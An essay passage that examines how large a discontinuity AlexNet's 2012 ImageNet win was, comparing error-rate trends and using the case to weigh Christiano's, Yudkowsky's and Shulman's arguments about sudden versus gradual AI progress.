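| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These figures use AlexNet's score without extra training photographs. With the official winning score of 15.3%, the jumps are 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years. All are below ten years, AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump.

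The weak part of the calculation is the earlier pace, which comes from a single comparison between 2010 and 2011. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of such a short trend is entirely ambiguous. Only four teams entered in 2011, down from eleven the year before. If the winning team, from Xerox, had not entered, the best score would have been Amsterdam's 31.0%, which was worse than the 2010 winner's. The earlier pace would then have been negative, and the formula would not have given a sensible answer.

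The organisers also changed some of the categories each year. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and images stayed the same. But Xerox won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, and its joint entry with a partner in 2012 had an error rate of 27.1%, so the 2012 set may have been somewhat harder. If so, the table slightly understates AlexNet's improvement.

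The jump looks much larger when AlexNet is compared with its rivals of the same year. The best program without a neural network had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 26.2% in 2012, an improvement of one point a year. AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of it. At that pace, the older methods would have needed about 10 years to catch up on the raw scale, 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal one. This comparison comes closer to measuring how much progress was lost by neglecting neural networks, but it relies on an equally short trend. The jump could therefore represent anything from 3 to 17 years of progress.

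### A jump or a change of pace

The contest continued until 2017, so later results can help show what kind of break AlexNet was. The scores for 2015 and 2017 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
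| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years |

The error rate fell by more percentage points in 2012 than in any other year, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did. On that measure, AlexNet looks like the start of a faster trend, and a forecaster who drew a new line through the scores of 2011, 2012 and 2013 would have predicted the next two years quite well. By 2015 the best program made fewer mistakes than a trained person, who gets about 5% wrong.

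AI Impacts found the same pattern in some older technologies. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time of the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 a year after that. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new class of materials appeared, and then by 5.7 a year. In vision, part of the faster pace must have come from more people trying, since six teams entered the contest in 2012 and 36 in 2014.

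### Longer records from vision and speech

Two years is a short baseline, but PASCAL VOC, another vision contest, had been running for longer. In one of its tasks, programs had to find objects in photographs and draw boxes around them. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) says that progress on this task had "plateaued in the last few years". The usual score rises as a program finds more of the objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. Girshick and colleagues used a convolutional network, first trained on a different task with more labels, and reached 53.3%. That was more than 30% better than the previous best result, which was therefore 41% or lower.

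A gain of at least 12 points would count as about 12 years of progress if the record had been rising by a point a year, and as infinitely many if the record had been completely flat. So a longer baseline makes the arrival of neural networks look more sudden. But it also shows a limit of measuring jumps in years, because a small gain can look enormous after a flat period.

Progress in recognizing conversational speech had also levelled off. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that in 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore argued that error rates were approaching a floor somewhere between 20% and 50%. In 2011, Microsoft's deep network had already reached a word error rate of 18.5% on recorded telephone calls. The 2017 blog post *performance trends in ai* describes the same history as fast progress that was flattening until deep networks produced a discontinuity in 2011.

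Grace also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that programs for vision and language tend to get stuck well below human ability. He said that a simple method gets a fair score, moderate effort improves it noticeably, and after that even huge effort brings smaller and smaller gains. This pattern fit the methods Davis had watched but was a poor guide to what would happen when researchers changed the method. Davis partly recognised this, since he named Hinton's recent success as a startling exception.

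Some records of AI progress show no sudden jump. *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) plots the logarithm of the error on six image benchmarks. Error fell over time on nearly all of them, and on some it followed a straight line, meaning that programs removed a roughly constant share of errors each year. AI Impacts found that chess programs made no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at past rates between 1984 and 2018.

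AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, from bridge lengths to book production, and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and of at least a hundred years in 15. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to an average. The largest jumps were much bigger than AlexNet's. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy an explosive releases for its weight, but no clear jump in energy per dollar, so the size of a jump can depend on the measure used.

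### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated sudden and gradual progress, mainly in future AI, in a series of written conversations in 2021. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year, so people would see the change coming. A summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that he gives the faster course about a one-in-three chance.

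He argues that if an improvement is obviously valuable, many people will work on it, using whatever approaches they can think of. They find the easy gains quickly, so no single team comes across a large one that everyone else missed. Progress then consists of many small advances by many groups, and the lucky and unlucky years mostly cancel out.

Christiano thinks new technologies fit this picture because they usually start out worse than what they will replace. Early cars and solar panels needed years of work to become competitive. When a lot of money is at stake, people notice a new technology and invest in it while it is still behind, so anyone can watch it catch up. Nobody looks at a technology with little at stake until it has overtaken the old one. Large jumps should therefore happen mostly in fields where few people work and the consequences are small.

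Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and took part in the conversations, illustrated this with the Wright brothers. Their first flight abruptly raised the height a powered aircraft could reach, which hardly anyone was working on, but did not lower the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to reduce. Christiano puts AlexNet in the same class, calling it a prototype that changed people's views very fast. He says the economically important changes came later and surprised people less.

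Go is a harder case for Christiano. Grace had found that Go programs were improving by about one stone a year, a stone being the usual unit of handicap between players. DeepMind's programs then improved so quickly that they were, by his best guess, about ten years ahead of schedule. He thinks this happened because Go programming was a small field, in which one programmer could hold the record, until a large company decided to spend money on it.

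Yudkowsky suspected that people choose units for measuring progress after the fact, to make the past look predictable. Christiano could answer that Grace's graph predated DeepMind's success. The same answer doesn't work for ImageNet, because AI Impacts chose its three scales years after the contest. Its most and least dramatic results differ by a factor of two.

### Precursors in technology and in impact

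Yudkowsky's main reply is that a technology can have close precursors that achieve almost nothing. The pile of uranium and graphite that became the first nuclear reactor was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have far less than 10% of the effect on the world. No earlier digital currency both contained most of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. In each case, somebody looking back can find a smooth series of technical steps, but people at the time saw no effect until there was suddenly a large one.

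AlexNet's precursors did have an impact, but in neighbouring markets that vision researchers weren't watching. LeNet's relatives read millions of cheques a day, and deep networks were already recognising speech on phones before AlexNet won. AlexNet seems to support him only if we look at photographs alone. LeNet-5 had the same basic plan in 1998, and neither it nor any other neural network made much difference to the recognition of photographs for the next fourteen years.

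AlexNet also had no threshold like that of a chain reaction. Removing a middle layer, or halving the width of a similar network, lowered accuracy by only a few points, so smaller and cheaper versions would have had intermediate scores. The jump came from the lack of earlier attempts. If several laboratories had entered the best network they could afford in every contest from 2010 on, the winning scores would probably have risen steeply over several years instead of jumping in one.

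The episode supports another of Yudkowsky's objections, that the world doesn't behave as if sensible people were taking every opportunity. He mostly had governments and large companies in mind, and said that jumps are more common than they would be "in a world of ideal agents". According to the blog summary, Christiano expects no "overhangs" in AI, meaning abilities that developers have neglected to switch on, because companies will make any simple change that improves their product tenfold. Vision researchers cared about accuracy on photographs and competed for it every year, but they still left a large improvement unused for about three years after graphics cards and labels had become cheap.

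Christiano argues that humans improved on chimpanzees so abruptly because evolution hadn't been selecting for technology or science, and a quantity nobody is trying to improve can change very fast. The summary compares this to a firm with excellent products that forgets to set up a sales department. This explanation works less well for AlexNet, because image recognition was exactly what the vision field was trying to improve. AlexNet is consistent with Christiano's rule only if the field was small or the stakes were low.

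### Shulman on friendly terrain

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, agreed with Christiano that the ideas people have explored so far are not very lumpy. He argued that individual breakthroughs average out across thousands or millions of contributors, and that this has been true in computer science too. He made a partial exception for AlexNet. He wrote that a milestone is more likely than usual to come at "an unusually friendly part/jump of a tech tree" (in strategy games, a chart of which inventions lead to which others), and gave the move of neural networks to GPUs as his example.

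He reasons that a big step passes more milestones because it covers more ground. Between 2010 and 2015 the winning error in the ImageNet contest fell by 24.6 percentage points, and 38% of that drop came in AlexNet's year. AlexNet therefore had a 38% chance of being the first program to reach a target picked at random between 28.2% and 3.57%, compared with 20% if all five years had brought equal progress. On a logarithmic scale the chance is only 22%, so 2012 looks nearly ordinary.

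Shulman's example also explains the size of the step better than its timing. Switching from ordinary processors to graphics cards made training tens of times faster, and a field can make that switch only once. But everybody could have made it for several years before the Toronto team did.

Shulman used the example to make a limited point. He thought most milestones would still fall in ordinary years, and that a leap in algorithms without precedent in computer science would be a coincidence on top of everything else that has to happen for AI to transform the world. AlexNet gives no reason to disagree, since nearly all its methods were old or small advances.

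### Whether computer vision was crowded in 2011

In an online discussion that followed, a critic pointed out that Christiano's rule depends on where someone draws the boundary of a field. In 1903 many people were working on flight, if balloons and airships count, but very few were working on powered aeroplanes. After any breakthrough, a defender of the rule can say that the winning approach was an uncrowded field of its own, so the rule can't be proved wrong and can't be used to predict anything.

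Computer vision in 2011 shows how much the boundary matters:

| Boundary | How crowded in 2011 | What the rule would have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision as a whole | strong groups in many countries, competing on several benchmarks | smooth progress |
| The ImageNet contest | 4 teams | jumps possible |
| Deep networks in the ImageNet contest | no teams | jumps likely |

Someone asked in 2011 whether computer vision was a busy field would have said yes and expected another improvement of two or three points. Grace quotes a 2013 email in which LeCun wrote that the "entire CV community was stunned" by the result. People inside the field had evidently also based their expectations on computer vision as a whole.

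Another participant suggested that the boundary is less of a problem than it seems, because progress is naturally more uneven in a narrow field than in a broad one, where the ups and downs of the narrow fields average out. The critic accepted this but asked how to take the average, since one narrow project can matter more than all the rest, as the atomic bomb did.

Benchmark records make the critic's point stronger, because a record is the best single result rather than an average. The five other teams in the 2012 contest had an average error of 28.9%. Including AlexNet lowers that average by about two points, to 26.8%, but AlexNet lowered the best error by almost ten points. Christiano's argument from averages therefore applies well to economic growth, since a country's output is a sum that one excellent firm hardly changes, and less well to contests like ImageNet, where one excellent program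 is enough to set a record.

Christiano replied to the critic that his claim about gradual progress applies to fields with a lot of spending and impact, and to most ways of measuring them. Image recognition in 2011 hardly qualifies. A serious attempt at AlexNet cost little more than a student's pay, and companies bid for Hinton's team only after it had won the ImageNet contest. If money is what makes a field crowded, Christiano's claim allows for a jump like AlexNet.

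With that answer, the rule still holds, but more narrowly. Christiano's argument starts from the premise that people will try the different approaches they know about. Vision researchers knew about neural networks, one of which had just beaten human volunteers at reading traffic signs, but had decided not to try them. A forecaster therefore has to consider how many people in a field are seriously trying each approach that might work, as well as how many people are in the field. In 2011, almost nobody was seriously trying large neural networks on photographs.

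A single episode can't settle the dispute, and people study AlexNet because it was a jump. Cotra proposed a fairer test, choosing a set of benchmarks in advance and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Christiano was willing to bet on almost any quantity. Yudkowsky replied that he could not say which trends would break, and he doubted they could agree on terms, since each thought his own view already fitted the ordinary world. They made no such bet in the conversation.

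### Whether such neglect could recur

The amount of money in AI is the best reason to think that a gain as cheap as AlexNet's won't go unused again. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's revenue for one quarter was $115.8 billion. In all of 2012 the company took in about $4 billion, which it now takes in roughly every three days. That revenue measures what customers spend on chips, not on research, but 1% of the quarter's total would still be more than a hundred times what the Canadian programme that supported Hinton's research spent in ten years.

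In 2021 Christiano said he expected spending on this scale before AI transformed the economy, and he named $100 billion as a possible price for training one model. Yudkowsky didn't rule that out, but said that if single projects began to cost more than $50 billion, observers should start leaning towards Christiano's view. Nvidia's sales cover the whole industry, so they don't meet that test, but they do show that AI has become the kind of field Christiano's rule is supposed to apply to.

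With so many well-funded competitors, somebody will probably soon try any improvement that fits into existing systems and helps in a small test. Christiano expected each innovation to help about as much as a modest increase in model size, and fewer of them to be surprising over time. The evidence from language models since then mostly supports this, because computing power has grown far more than the efficiency of the methods.

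Heavy spending does not guarantee that competition works quickly, though. In the same conversations, Christiano predicted that rivals would erode Nvidia's large profit margins. Five years later, Nvidia's quarterly profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of its revenue. If rivals have not competed away the most visible profits in the industry in that time, an unfashionable research idea could easily go unused for several years.

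The money is also concentrated on one family of methods. Nearly all the leading systems are large neural networks built on the transformer or something close to it. Koch and Peterson call what followed the switch to deep learning an "epistemic monoculture". The pressures they describe once worked against neural networks and would now favour them. A student who proposes a quite different method has to beat one on which companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

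Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that larger versions of the same design would not produce truly general AI, which would need at least one more major change of architecture. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a small group could find such a new approach. AlexNet is an obvious precedent, since three people with two graphics cards overtook every established team in their field.

The episode is a weaker precedent for a small group staying ahead. Within a year, half of the contest's entrants had beaten AlexNet's score, because the Toronto team had published its methods. A company that kept a similar discovery secret could stay ahead for longer. Christiano accepts that outsiders may see a sudden jump when a large private project reveals its work.

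A neglected approach would also be harder to prove now than in 2012. The Toronto team could show the value of dropout and rectified units on hardware that cost $600. Some later methods, including the transformer, seem to show their full advantage only in much larger training runs, which a university can't afford and a company won't pay for without evidence. This is the trap gwern described, but the experiments now cost more.

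If somebody did escape from it, the jump could be larger than AlexNet's. In 2012 Google's biggest neural network experiment used perhaps eight times as much arithmetic as AlexNet, so even a rich company could not immediately go much further. If a university team proved a new method today at the scale of GPT-2, companies would have room to scale it up at least 5,000-fold, to the scale of GPT-4, on computers they already own. Some of that room might be useless, because chips and software designed for transformers may suit a different method badly, as the processors of the 1990s suited neural networks badly. But if the new method did run well on those machines, its owners could go from a small demonstration to a very large system in months.

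If the field neglects the next approach, a few groups will probably still pursue it, as happened with neural networks, and today's budgets could support many more of them. There were too few groups working on neural networks to try the obvious experiments promptly. More AI funding helps prevent such delays only if some of it goes to people who disagree with the majority about what will work.
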